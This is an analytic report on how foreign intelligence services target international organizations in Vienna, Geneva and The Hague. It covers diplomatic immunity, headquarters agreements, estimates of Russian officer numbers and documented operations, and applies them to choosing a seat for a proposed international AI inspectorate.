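# Espionage in Vienna, Geneva and The Hague and the choice of a seat for an international AI inspectorate

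## Diplomatic cover and the protection of international organizations

Most of the international organizations that inspect weapons programmes, negotiate disarmament or try international crimes have their seats in Vienna, Geneva or The Hague. Member states send diplomats to deal with these organizations, and some of the diplomats are intelligence officers. The host state has limited legal means against these officers, mainly because of headquarters agreements and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, which governs embassies. A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an organization and its host state that sets out immunities, access to the seat and the host's duty to protect it.

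An AI inspectorate would need such an agreement too. This proposed international body would use inspections, declarations and reports from insiders to check whether states and companies comply with an agreement on AI. No such body exists as of December 2026, so any judgement of its exposure to spies is an inference from existing organizations.

States can settle the host's terms before a new body opens. In 1996 delegations in Geneva decided to put Austria's promises as host of the nuclear test-ban commission into a draft host-country agreement, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Informe del Colaborador de la Presidencia sobre la situación* (1996). The parties can also add to an agreement later, as Austria and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did for the agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf.

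### The organizations and their secrets

The table lists the main bodies in each city. Geneva also houses the International Labour Organization, the World Meteorological Organization and the World Trade Organization.

| City | Organization | Work | Secrets it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | IAEA | Checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons | States' nuclear declarations, inspection plans and findings |
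| Vienna | Preparatory Commission for the test-ban treaty (CTBTO) | Runs a worldwide network that detects nuclear explosions | Station data and internal technical assessments |
| Vienna | Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | Security talks and field missions | Negotiating positions, unpublished field reports |
| Vienna | Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) | Coordinates oil output | Production plans before their announcement |
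| Geneva | UN Office and UN human rights office | Conferences, human rights investigations | Names of witnesses and sources |
| Geneva | Conference on Disarmament | Negotiates arms control treaties | Draft texts and governments' positions |
| Geneva | World Health Organization | Tracks disease | Early, unconfirmed outbreak reports |
| Geneva | International Telecommunication Union | Coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits | Correspondence on planned satellite systems |
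| Geneva | World Intellectual Property Organization | Handles international patent applications | Inventions before publication |
| Geneva | International Committee of the Red Cross | Visits prisoners, traces missing people | Names of detainees, confidential reports to governments |
| The Hague | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Inspects chemical sites | Declarations, sample analyses, company secrets |
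| The Hague | International Criminal Court | Tries war crimes and related offences | Witnesses' identities, sealed warrants |
| The Hague | International Court of Justice | Decides disputes between states | Deliberations and draft judgments |
| The Hague | Europol | Supports European police forces | Criminal intelligence from member states |

An AI inspectorate would combine secrets that several of these bodies hold separately. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which states declare their large-scale use of AI chips and verifiers test whether the declarations are true and complete, using features of the chips, devices attached to them, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. The inspectorate would then know which engineers had reported on their employer or government. It would also keep a register of declared computing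 sites and their past uses, and a calendar of inspections. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose routine visits to the most important facilities and further visits when monitoring data show an anomaly. A state that learned a date in advance could move or disguise the work. The inspected companies' models, training data and code would also need protection. How much of this information would be held at the seat depends on the design. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) envisage a data centre that all sides have verified and that runs computations without exposing private inputs. Such a centre would be an obvious target if it were at headquarters. If it were elsewhere, the seat would hold mostly names, dates and findings. Baker and colleagues judge that the methods based on people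 need relatively little preparation, whereas the hardware methods still need substantial research. A new inspectorate would therefore probably rely on informants, and their identities would be among the first targets for espionage.

### Official and non-official cover

An intelligence officer abroad needs a plausible reason to be there. Under official cover, the officer poses as a diplomat or other employee of an embassy or mission, which usually brings immunity from prosecution. The job also provides a protected building, sealed diplomatic bags and a reason to invite an inspector to lunch. However, the host country knows the officer's name and employer and can watch both. Under non-official cover, the officer poses as a private person, such as a student or businessman. This makes the officer harder to identify, but there is no immunity, and an officer who is discovered can go to prison.

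Cities that host many international organizations offer more diplomatic posts for intelligence officers under official cover. Murphy explained in *Austria expels three Russian diplomats over signals spying* (2026) that larger countries often have separate ambassadors to Austria, to the OSCE and to the UN bodies in Vienna, each with an embassy or mission to staff. In April 2022, Russia had 68 diplomats accredited to Austria and 144 accredited to the organizations there, according to Vindobona's *Expulsion*.

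Most accredited staff may be ordinary diplomats, but they are hard to tell from spies because they collect information too. Article 3 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lists finding out about conditions in the host country "by all lawful means" among an embassy's functions. A mission to an organization is also there partly to learn what the organization is doing and report home. A first secretary who asks about next month's inspections may be a diplomat or a spy. To identify a spy, the host's counterintelligence service has to catch the person using bribery, blackmail or interception.

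An intelligence officer's recruit usually has less legal protection than the officer. Staff of the organization have immunity for their official acts, which would hardly include passing documents to a foreign intelligence service. However, under the IAEA's agreement with Austria and the one the OPCW (1997) concluded with the Netherlands, senior officials, at UN grade P-5 and above, have the immunities of diplomats of comparable rank. The organization would have to lift that immunity before the host could try one of them for spying.

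### What a host can do about a suspected officer

The host can block diplomats before they arrive. Under Article 4 of the 1961 convention, a new ambassador needs the host's prior consent, the *agrément*, which the host may refuse without giving reasons. Article 7 lets the sending state choose the rest of the embassy's staff freely, though the host may ask for the names of military attachés in advance. The host can still declare any of them unacceptable under Article 9 before they enter the country, or withhold their visas. Article 11 also lets it insist that the embassy stay within a reasonable size.

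Once the officer is in post, police cannot arrest or detain a diplomat (Article 29), and courts cannot try one (Article 31). Under Article 37, embassy clerks and technicians have the same protection in criminal cases, unless they are nationals or permanent residents of the host state. Only the sending state can waive this immunity, and it must do so expressly (Article 32). So a host that wants a trial has to ask for a waiver from the government it suspects of the spying. In April 2026 Austria's foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador over antennas on Russian diplomatic buildings and asked Moscow to lift the immunity of three embassy employees so that prosecutors could investigate. Moscow refused, according to the broadcaster ORF, as summarized in *Austria expels three Russian Embassy staff over suspected antenna spying in Vienna* (Blackburn, 2026).

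The remaining option was expulsion. Under Article 9, a host may at any time, without giving reasons, declare a diplomat *persona non grata*, an unwelcome person whom the sending state must then recall. If the sending state does not act within a reasonable period, the host may stop recognizing the person as a member of the embassy. JURIST's *Austria expels four Russian diplomats for breach of international agreements* (2023) describes the declaration as removing immunity, but under Article 39 immunity normally lasts until the person leaves or a reasonable time for leaving has run out, so the declaration does not allow the host to arrest the person immediately.

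Expulsion requires no proof or cooperation, but it can provoke retaliation. Austria expelled four Russian diplomats in February 2023, and two weeks later Moscow expelled four members of the Austrian embassy, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow deports four Austrian diplomats in tit for tat move* (2023) reported. Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, credits the convention's success partly to reciprocity, since every state that receives diplomats also sends some. Reciprocity also makes hosts hesitate to expel diplomats, because a country with a small embassy in Moscow loses a larger share of its staff in an even exchange. Even after an expulsion, the sending state can try again with a new officer.

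Officers under non-official cover and most recruited sources have no immunity, so a host state can prosecute them if its criminal law covers the act. Blackburn noted that, as of May 2026, Austrian law punished foreign spying only if it targeted Austrian interests.

### Why missions to an organization are harder to limit

A host state has a say in who runs an embassy because the embassy deals with its government. A permanent mission deals with the international organization instead. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts treaties, concluded in 1968 that members of a mission are not accredited to the host state and enter into no direct relationship with it, so the head of a mission does not need the host's consent (*agrément*). The organization does not approve the appointment either. The Commission quoted a legal scholar's remark that member states had never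 granted the UN Secretary-General a right to reject their delegates.

This freedom is justified because a host that could turn away delegates at will could decide which governments take part in the organization's work, and no rival of the host would accept such a seat for an inspectorate. The Austrian and Dutch agreements apply even to states with which the host has no diplomatic relations. The OPCW's treaty has 193 states parties, according to *Chemical Weapons* by the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, and each state may send representatives to The Hague, whatever the Dutch government thinks of that state.

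Governments tried to write a general rule in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Representation of States* of 1975. It has no counterpart to Article 9 of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. The host must let members of a mission enter (Article 79). If one of them gravely and manifestly breaks the host's criminal law, the sending state must waive immunity or remove the person, unless the act was performed in carrying out the mission's functions. The host may take measures necessary for its own protection, but must consult the sending state about them (Article 77). When it joined, Guatemala reserved the right to declare such people undesirable without giving reasons. The convention had not taken effect by November 2025, when it had 34 of the 35 parties it needs. Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands are not on the list of parties in the United Nations' *Convention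 de Vienne sur la représentation des États* (1975).

The answer therefore depends on each headquarters agreement, and the agreements differ. The Austrian one, signed in 1957, appears in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (1959). Section 27 obliges Austria to ease the entry of mission staff and to issue their visas promptly. Austria may not bar or expel anyone for activity in an official capacity with the agency. It may require a person to leave only for "an abuse of the right of residence", with the foreign minister's approval and, for a member state's representative, after consulting that state. For those with diplomatic status, Austria must also follow the customary procedure for embassy staff of similar rank, most naturally a declaration of *persona non grata*. Austria can thus expel a spy from a mission to the IAEA, but it must have a ground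 and consult first, while Article 9 requires neither for an embassy. Section 36 obliges the member state to waive immunity where it would impede justice, but the member state itself judges whether it would.

The Dutch text is looser. Article 14 of the OPCW agreement contains a similar safeguard against expulsion, with the abuse-of-residence test and a role for the OPCW's Director-General, but it covers only experts and the representatives and officials of other organizations, not mission staff. Articles 15 and 16 give mission staff the privileges of embassy staff under the 1961 convention, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Protocol Guide for International organisations* names that convention or the applicable headquarters agreement as the basis for every case. The most likely reading is that the Netherlands can use Article 9 of the 1961 convention against mission staff, subject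 to the same ban on expelling people for their official activity. For UN agencies such as those in Geneva, a 1947 UN convention has a formula close to Austria's, which allows expulsion for abuse of residence through ordinary diplomatic procedure.

The extra hurdles may be low in practice. AP's *Austria expels 4 Russian diplomats from Vienna* (2023) reports that two of the four worked at the embassy and two at the mission to the UN. The foreign ministry declared the embassy pair *personae non gratae* under Article 9 and accused the mission pair of acts "incompatible with the Headquarters Agreement". It gave no details in either case, and all four had a week to leave. The host's main disadvantage with missions is that it has no right to approve the ambassador and has a duty to admit the staff.

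### Who protects the building

Inviolability means that the host's officials may not enter without permission. Article 22 of the 1961 convention makes embassies inviolable and gives the host a special duty to protect them from intrusion and damage. Permanent missions have the same protection under both the Austrian and the Dutch agreements, and the organizations have their own protection. Austrian officials on duty may not enter the IAEA's seat without the Director General's consent (section 9). Dutch officials need express permission to enter the OPCW and must leave when asked. They may presume consent only in a fire, if they cannot reach anyone in time (Article 7). Europol's headquarters are also inviolable under its agreement in the Tractatenblad (1998), the Dutch treaty series.

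Police protection therefore stops at the boundary. Austria must use due diligence to prevent intrusions into the IAEA's headquarters and disturbances near it, and must post police at the boundary as required. It sends police inside only at the Director General's request (section 10). The Dutch duty towards the OPCW is slightly wider, since it covers the "security" of the headquarters as well as its tranquillity and extends police protection to the vicinity (Article 8). Inside the premises, the organization has to provide its own guards, check its own staff, search for listening devices and defend its network.

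Spying crosses that boundary all the time. The host's service may see an inspector meet a known intelligence officer in a café but has no right to search the inspector's desk. The organization's security staff may notice that somebody has opened files unrelated to his work but cannot follow him home or tap his telephone, so each side has only part of the evidence. The articles on protecting the seat do not commit either host to passing on warnings from its intelligence service.

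The Russian antennas in Vienna are a harder case. ORF reported that they could intercept data that international organizations sent by satellite internet. The antennas stood on the roofs of diplomatic buildings, and Austrian police could enter neither those buildings nor the organizations' offices. Austria could expel three people, but expulsions do not remove the antennas.

The archives of the IAEA and the OPCW are inviolable wherever they are. The OPCW's definition of archives, like Europol's, expressly includes computer data, which the IAEA's 1957 list does not mention. An AI inspectorate would want the newer wording, and might want it to name model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Such a clause would bar the host from seizing or searching the files, but it would place no duty on a foreign service that copied them, because the agreement binds only the host and the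 organization.

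## Estimating how many intelligence officers a host city attracts

An international organization's exposure to espionage depends partly on how many foreign intelligence officers work in its host city. A host can count accredited diplomats exactly but can only estimate how many of them are spies. The most useful official estimate comes from Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service (FIS), which judged in 2023 that at least a third of the roughly 220 staff at Russian missions in Geneva and Bern, or about 73 people, worked for intelligence services. Austria has published detailed counts of Russian staff, which allow a rough range for Vienna. There is too little evidence to make an estimate for The Hague.

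### Why officers gather around organizations

Austrian figures show how many potential cover posts the organizations add. In May 2024 Austria's foreign minister answered a parliamentary question with a list of Russian staff in Austria (Schallenberg, 2024). Of the 258 staff, 129 worked at missions to international organizations, in posts Russia would not have if Vienna hosted only embassies.

Delegates and staff are also targets. In 2022 Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service (FIS, or NDB in German) called Geneva an "ideal operating environment" for officers under cover, because they can easily meet many potential sources among its organizations, missions, universities and trading companies, according to Swissinfo's *Russian spies pose increasing threat to international Geneva*. In June 2026 the service wrote that Russian officers posing as diplomats attend UN meetings partly to look for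 people to recruit (NDB 2026).

Some officers come for reasons unrelated to the organizations. Switzerland belongs to the Schengen area, where travellers cross borders without routine checks, and Geneva lies next to France. Swissinfo described the country as a good place to hand over information gathered elsewhere. *Switzerland's Security 2025* (Federal Intelligence Service, 2025) mentions officers who enter briefly to meet a source, under covers such as business person or tourist. A count of accredited staff leaves these officers out. A large conference gives the officer and the source an ordinary reason to travel.

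Low legal risk may make a host city more attractive, at least to recruits and to officers under non-official cover. Nobody has measured how many officers Austria's narrow espionage law draws to Vienna beyond those who would come for the international organizations anyway.

An AI inspectorate would bring its host city posts that spies can use as cover, people to target and meetings. The host can influence how large embassies grow, whom it admits or expels, what its criminal law covers and how many people it employs to watch suspects. It has the least influence over missions to international organizations because, as Schallenberg told parliament, the headquarters agreements do not limit their size. He also pointed out that even when a host demands cuts at an embassy, the sending state decides who stays. Moscow could therefore keep its spies and recall ordinary diplomats.

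The number of intelligence officers a new organization attracts also depends on what the city already hosts, because governments can give new work to diplomats already there. Iran, for example, staffs its representation at the IAEA with people from its general mission to the organizations in Vienna, according to a second reply by Schallenberg, from August 2024. An inspectorate in Vienna or Geneva might therefore create few new posts, but officers already in the city could target it at once. A city with few missions would start with fewer officers, though member states would probably open missions there once the inspectorate arrived.

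### The Swiss estimates

The figure of 220 covers diplomats and technical-administrative staff in both Geneva and Bern. Newsday quoted it from the FIS annual report published in June 2023, and AFP's *Switzerland a magnet for Russian, Chinese spies, Bern says* (2023) quoted the same estimate from the service's director, Christian Dussey. Neither account explains how the FIS arrived at its estimate of a third.

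The headcount is reliable. The Swiss foreign ministry put it at 218, according to Ukrinform's *Russia poses biggest espionage threat in Switzerland*. The proportion is a judgement, and because the FIS said "at least", 73 is the lower end of its estimate. Ukrinform's *Switzerland hosts largest number of Russian spies across Europe*, citing Bloomberg, reported that an FIS official gave members of a parliamentary committee a figure of about 80. The same article put this at a fifth of the Russian spies operating in Europe, which would mean about 400 in all.

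In 2018 Swissinfo reported that two Swiss newspapers had seen a confidential assessment that one in four Russian diplomats in the country was a spy. The rise to a third by 2023 does not prove that Moscow sent more officers, because the later figure also included technical staff and the FIS may have identified more people in the meantime.

The Swiss Federal Intelligence Service (FIS) gave no new proportion in its 2026 chapter on espionage. It wrote that a few states each employ dozens of suspected officers in Switzerland, mostly disguised as diplomatic, consular or technical staff, and that Russia still has the largest presence. Swissinfo's *Swiss security situation is worsening, says intelligence chief* likewise mentions "dozens" of suspected Russian officers. Whether there are now more or fewer than 73 is not public. The FIS has, however, raised its assessment of the threat from high in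 2023 and 2025 to very high in 2026, and it expects the threat to increase further.

China comes second in the Swiss assessments. In 2023 the FIS believed that dozens of intelligence officers worked at Chinese missions, significantly fewer than at Russian ones, and that China relied more on people posing as scientists, journalists or business people. It repeated in 2026 that Chinese officers travel more often under other identities than as diplomats. Staff lists therefore reveal less about China than about Russia. Schallenberg's August reply lists 46 accredited diplomats and technical staff at the Chinese embassy in Vienna and 119 at the Russian embassy. An inspectorate that worried only about diplomats would overlook officers posing as visiting researchers or company representatives, who would have plausible reasons to talk to its inspectors.

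### Counts for Vienna and The Hague

Schallenberg's two replies make it possible to track the number of Russian staff in Austria by type of mission. The table combines diplomats and technical staff, except in the last row.

| Russian accredited staff in Austria | Early 2022 | March 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embassy in Vienna and consulate in Salzburg | 146 | 129 | 125 |
| Mission to the international organizations | 88 | 80 | 77 |
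| Two missions to the OSCE | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Total | 288 | 258 | 247 |
| Diplomats only | 161 | 142 | 134 |

Vindobona counted 144 Russians at the organizations in April 2022. That count probably included technical staff, since only 94 Russian diplomats worked there at the start of that year.

By August 2024 the missions to the organizations had shrunk by about 14%, as had the embassy and consulate together, although Austria had no power to cap the missions. Schallenberg gave no reason for this. Turnover was higher than the totals suggest, with 110 Russian staff leaving and 80 arriving between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and spring 2024. Austrian counterintelligence had to work out which of the 80 new arrivals might be spies.

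The decline seems to have continued. *Austria Is Strengthening Its Defences Against russian Cyberattacks, Disinformation, and Espionage* (2026), published by the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, cites Austria's foreign ministry for a 23% fall in Russian diplomatic personnel since 2022. Ukraine is at war with Russia and is not a neutral source on Russian spying, but the figure fits the earlier trend. It is unclear whether "diplomatic personnel" includes technical staff. A 23% fall from early 2022 would leave about 124 diplomats if the figure covers only diplomats, or about 222 people if it covers all staff.

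The choice of dates can change the result, and Schallenberg warned that staff numbers often fluctuate several times a week. Brandstätter (2023) complained in a parliamentary motion, *Minimierung russischen bilateralen Personals in Österreich*, that 64 Russian diplomats were accredited to Austria itself in March 2023, two more than on 1 January 2022. Schallenberg later gave figures for early 2022 of 64 at the embassy and three in Salzburg, which would mean there was no increase.

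It is harder to establish how many of these people are spies than it is in Switzerland. The members of parliament who questioned Schallenberg cited experts who put the share at about a third of diplomatic staff. A third of all 247 accredited Russians would be about 82 officers. Journalists have identified far fewer. According to the Kyiv Independent, the newspaper Falter reported in March 2024 on a dossier about 23 Russian diplomats said to do intelligence work. Heute's *Spionage in Wien* (2026) describes an investigation that linked 21 to intelligence services, eight of them at the embassy. The other 13 presumably worked mostly at missions to the organizations.

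The press numbers are lower partly because they include only people against whom someone has gathered evidence, and they may also leave out technical staff. The same members of parliament cited a report by the news site ZackZack that Austria's domestic intelligence service, the DSN, had recommended expelling 14 Russian spies, about half of whom worked in technical and support jobs. A range of roughly 20 to 80 Russian officers in Vienna is therefore defensible, and its upper end is close to the Swiss estimate.

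No comparable count exists for The Hague. Swissinfo reported that the Netherlands, Ireland, Belgium and the Czech Republic expelled 43 Russian embassy staff between them in 2022, and in February 2023 the Dutch government announced a limit on the number of Russian diplomats. These measures probably left fewer intelligence officers under official cover, but nobody can rank The Hague against Vienna and Geneva by number of officers without knowing how many Russians remain at the embassy and at the mission to the OPCW.

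### What the estimates leave out

Allegations that a diplomat is an intelligence officer often remain unproven, because immunity keeps most cases out of court and the evidence is rarely tested in public. A large staff does not prove spying either. Turkey, for example, had 35 diplomats in Austria outside its embassy and UN mission, probably because many people of Turkish origin live there and need consular services.

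Not all intelligence officers in a host city spy on international organizations. Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service (NDB) wrote that a considerable part of Russian intelligence activity in the country targets other foreign bodies there, and that Russian officers approach staff of international organizations in Geneva, among others. The same officers also collect information on Swiss politics and arms, spread propaganda and obtain goods. Many smaller services mainly watch their own emigrants, according to the NDB. An inspectorate would therefore interest only some of the officers in its host city, and no published figure shows how many.

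On the other hand, the estimates omit the sources that officers recruit. Swissinfo reported that some officers posing as diplomats were suspected of running up to five sources at a time. Because five is the maximum, multiplying it by 73 officers would overstate the number of sources. But even if each officer ran only one or two, more people would be passing information to Russia than the estimate of officers suggests, and some of them could work inside an organization.

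### Whether expulsions push officers into other countries

In June 2022, after several European states had expelled Russian officers, the Federal Intelligence Service's (FIS) *Switzerland's Security 2022* warned that Russia might send its people to states that had expelled none, such as Switzerland. If many had moved there, the number of Russian staff in Switzerland should have risen. A year later the FIS reported that the number of Russian officers in Switzerland had remained stable, while expulsions had weakened Russian intelligence elsewhere in Europe and in North America. The number of accredited Russian staff also remained stable in Switzerland, but it fell in Austria, which had expelled only a few.

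This counts against a large movement of officers but does not rule out a smaller one. Moscow could have replaced ordinary diplomats with officers whom other countries had expelled, without changing the total. The 80 arrivals in Austria could have included such officers. When members of parliament asked Schallenberg whether Austria had accredited any Russians expelled by other European states, he gave no number. He replied that EU and Schengen countries exchange data on Russian mission staff through databases for which his ministry was not responsible. In Switzerland, the total may have stayed level because the authorities kept officers out. The FIS had urged them in 2022 to make full use of their powers to prevent entry.

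A simpler explanation that fits the figures better is that most Russian officers stayed in the states that expelled few of them, so those states' share grew as other states sent officers home. The Federal Intelligence Service's *Switzerland's Security 2023* (2023) places Switzerland among the European states with the most Russian officers under diplomatic cover, partly because it hosts international organizations. A host city can therefore become more exposed relative to others even if no new officers arrive.

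Displacement could still come later. The NDB wrote in 2026 that Russian services were rebuilding or expanding their presence in Europe wherever nobody stopped them, because they still prefer trained officers to meet sources in person. Austria expelled four Russian diplomats in October 2026 (Euronews, *Spionageverdacht*, 2026), a few weeks after Hungary had expelled ten embassy staff (NV, *Austria expels four Russian diplomats suspected of Kremlin espionage operations*, 2026). If expulsions do push officers towards more lenient hosts, Russia should try to accredit more people in such countries during 2027.

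### How many suspects a service can watch

The number of officers matters because watching each one around the clock takes several people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one watcher on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Doing this for 73 suspects would take about 307 people. AFP reported that Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service (FIS) had 450 staff in 2023, who also had to deal with terrorism, violent extremism, arms proliferation and cyberattacks.

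A single watcher would not be enough, because the suspect would soon recognize the same face or leave by another door. This example assumes that four people follow each suspect at any one time, though real teams may be larger. Each suspect would then require about 17 people, and all 73 would require more than 1,200. The whole FIS could follow 26 suspects if it did nothing else, and a surveillance unit of 60 could follow three.

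In practice, a service does not need to follow everyone day and night. Officers under official cover have a known workplace, and the service can concentrate on days when it expects a meeting. It can also intercept communications, and the FIS can get help from the cantons. But the most intrusive methods are also used against few people. The FIS reports that in 2025 it used measures requiring court approval, such as telephone tapping, tracking devices and hacking, against 24 people across all its fields of work. Of the 209 measures approved, counting each extension separately, 29 concerned espionage.

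A host service therefore has to choose its targets, and will often put threats to its own government, army and industry first. An AI inspectorate could not assume that anyone was following a diplomat who invited one of its inspectors to lunch.

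## What spies have done to organizations in the three cities

Intelligence officers have tried to spy on international organizations in these cities from a car outside the building, by getting a job on the staff, by intercepting communications and by recruiting insiders. The evidence is best for The Hague, where the Dutch government published accounts of two operations it stopped in 2018 and 2022. In Vienna, Austria expelled three Russians over rooftop antennas in 2026, but officials have said little about what the antennas picked up. In Geneva, Swiss intelligence describes recruitment around the UN as a standing practice, but individual cases rarely become public.

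All of these cases concern Russia, partly because European governments have been more willing to accuse Russia in public than to accuse other countries. Other states may have spied as much without getting caught. The list also over-represents failed operations, because successful ones normally stay secret.

### The Hague, 2018: a car beside the chemical weapons inspectorate

On 13 April 2018 the Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD) stopped four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, who were preparing to hack the OPCW's networks. The Dutch general intelligence service (AIVD) and British services helped, according to the official press release in ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). The Russians had left a car fitted with electronic equipment in a neighbouring hotel's car park, according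 to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* (2018). The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), a letter to parliament from the minister, Ank Bijleveld, says the equipment could intercept and manipulate wifi traffic.

This was a close-access operation, which requires someone to be physically near the target. Wifi signals fade over a short distance, so an attacker has to come to the building to exploit them. Such an attack can bypass some of an organization's defences against hackers on the internet.

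US prosecutors announced charges on 4 October 2018, the day the Dutch government went public. They alleged that the four had travelled on Russian diplomatic passports and had planned to go on to the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland. The four may have had no immunity despite their passports, because immunity under the 1961 Vienna Convention depends mainly on holding a post in the host country. The MIVD nevertheless escorted them out of the Netherlands the day it caught them and kept the equipment they left behind. Bijleveld wrote that the service had acted to protect the OPCW's integrity, but she did not explain why the government expelled the four instead of prosecuting them.

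The Spiez laboratory carries out tests for the OPCW. Dutch and Swiss media reported that it had examined samples linked to the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and to gas attacks in Syria, according to DW. The GRU could therefore have sought information on the same investigations in both the Netherlands and Switzerland. Swissinfo's *Russian agents ‘tried to spy on Swiss chemicals lab’* reports that Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service (FIS) confirmed it had worked with Dutch and British partners to stop an illegal action against Swiss infrastructure. The Swiss foreign ministry summoned the Russian ambassador, according to Fox News' *Dutch ousted 2 Russians over alleged Swiss lab hack attempt*.

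The Swiss accounts mention two suspects, not four, and DW puts their expulsion in March 2018, but the accounts most likely describe the same operation. The March date may come from confusion with an announcement on 26 March that the Netherlands would expel two other Russians working for intelligence. Swiss prosecutors also suspected the two men in the Swiss accounts of an earlier attempt to hack the World Anti-Doping Agency's office in Lausanne. The Swiss justice ministry allowed a prosecution over Spiez, according to 1815.ch's *Nach Cyberattacke auf die Welt-Anti-Doping-Agentur Wada in Lausanne*, but by then the suspects were out of reach.

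Bijleveld did not say what had first alerted the MIVD, but she said cooperation with foreign services had played a big part, according to Dutch News' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). The MIVD examined the equipment and found that it had also been used in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia. One of the officers had worked on an operation against Malaysia's investigation into the loss of flight MH17.

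This travel record matters more for the choice of a seat than the number of Russian diplomats in The Hague does. The team went wherever its target was, and would presumably have gone to a small town too. The OPCW escaped harm because its host had a capable intelligence service with partners willing to help.

A headquarters agreement could hardly remove a weak point like the hotel car park. The Dutch duty to protect the OPCW extends to the area around its building, but anyone can book a room at the hotel next door. An AI inspectorate could ask for a site with controlled ground around it and keep sensitive work off wireless networks. Outside laboratories would need similar precautions. If the inspectorate sent chips or data to laboratories abroad, it would also depend on those countries' security services, possibly without any agreement that defined their duties.

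The case also raises the question of when a host government tells an organization that it has been targeted. The Dutch foreign ministry briefed the OPCW's Director-General on the day of the press conference, according to UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack*. That was almost six months after the operation, although the ministry may have warned him earlier. Moscow denied the accusations. Bijleveld wrote that the government had taken the unusual step of exposing the officers in order to hamper further operations abroad.

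### The Hague, 2022: an intern at the International Criminal Court

In April 2022 Sergey Cherkasov, a GRU officer using the Brazilian identity "Viktor Muller Ferreira", travelled from Brazil to the Netherlands to start an internship at the International Criminal Court. The Dutch authorities refused him entry and put him on the first flight back. The AIVD (2022) publicly identified him two months later.

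Cherkasov was an "illegal", an officer who lives under a false identity with no visible link to the state that sent him. Illegals train for a long time, and their cover generally takes years to build. It gives them access to information that a Russian national would not get, but it brings no immunity because it is a form of non-official cover.

The court was investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine and crimes committed during the 2008 war in Georgia. As an intern, Cherkasov would have had access to its building and systems. The AIVD thought that he could have gathered intelligence, recruited sources and arranged access to the court's digital systems, and that he might have influenced criminal proceedings. He never started work, so this is a forecast, and the evidence for his false identity is firmer. The AIVD gave his real and assumed names and birth dates, and released a document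 about his invented life with its *Cover identity of Russian intelligence officer* (2022).

The AIVD did not say how it discovered Cherkasov. The court was expecting him, so its own selection process had evidently not exposed him. The AIVD sent an official report to the immigration service, which was enough to keep him out, and also informed the court. Refusing him entry required no trial or waiver of immunity, and it stopped him before he saw any of the court's files.

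Such a cover takes years to build, so the GRU must have begun well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. A service that wanted someone inside an AI inspectorate could also start before states had chosen a seat, perhaps by giving an officer a false nationality and a degree in computer science. The officer could then apply for a job in whichever city they chose. Extra checks on applicants from rival states would not catch the officer, who would appear to come from somewhere else.

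The inspectorate would therefore need help with vetting. An organization can check diplomas and references, but it has no intelligence service to find out whether an applicant's childhood is invented. If the host helps, however, it learns who works there and could use security as a pretext to keep out people it dislikes. The inspectorate can limit the damage from any vetting mistake by restricting what interns, contractors and seconded staff can see, for example by keeping the names of informants from interns.

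### Vienna, 2026: antennas on diplomatic roofs

The Russian antennas in Vienna stood on the embassy and especially on a residential complex for diplomatic staff in the Donaustadt district. Murphy reported that Austria's domestic intelligence service, the DSN, had warned for years that the antennas could intercept other states' satellite communications. When Moscow refused in April 2026 to lift the immunity of three embassy employees, Austria declared them *personae non gratae*. Vindobona's *Austria Expels Three Suspected Russian Spies Disguised as Diplomats* dates this to mid-April. All three had left by 4 May, when the government confirmed the expulsions.

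It is much less certain what the antennas intercepted. The government said they could be used for spying. When journalists asked why the installations were a particular threat, the DSN's head, Sylvia Mayer, referred only to their size and nature. The more specific claim, about international organizations' satellite internet traffic, comes from ORF. The foreign ministry confirmed ORF's report without giving details, so it is unclear whether the ministry meant to endorse that claim.

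News agencies also described the suspicion differently. According to *Austria Expels 3 Russian Diplomats on Suspicion of Spying* (2026), an AFP report carried by The Moscow Times, the authorities believed that the installations served to "collect and transmit data via satellite internet". This could include interception but could also mean that Russia was sending home material gathered in other ways.

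The journalist Erich Moechel studied high-resolution maps and concluded that the antennas were precisely aligned with international organizations and major communication hubs, according to Vindobona's *A Blow to “Antennenwald”*. The direction of a dish suggests what it might receive, but not what anyone recorded or managed to read. Neither the foreign minister nor Mayer named an organization that had lost data. A criminal investigation might have tested the evidence, but Moscow blocked it by refusing to lift immunity. It is also doubtful whether Austrian law covered interception aimed only at an organization.

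The suspicion is technically plausible. A communications satellite usually sends its signal over an area much larger than a city, and a suitable dish inside that area can pick up data meant for someone else. Encryption can hide the content, but the timing and volume of messages may still be revealing. If an AI inspectorate suddenly exchanged far more data than usual with a team in one country, an eavesdropper might guess where the next inspection would be.

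Austrian pressure had some effect even though police could not enter the buildings. On 11 November 2026 the foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said three installations had been taken down, according to News.at's *Regierung verschärft Spionagegesetz* (2026). She said the antenna forest had thinned, which suggests that other antennas remain. She also said the government had refused entry visas in 63 cases and expelled eight Russian diplomats since it took office.

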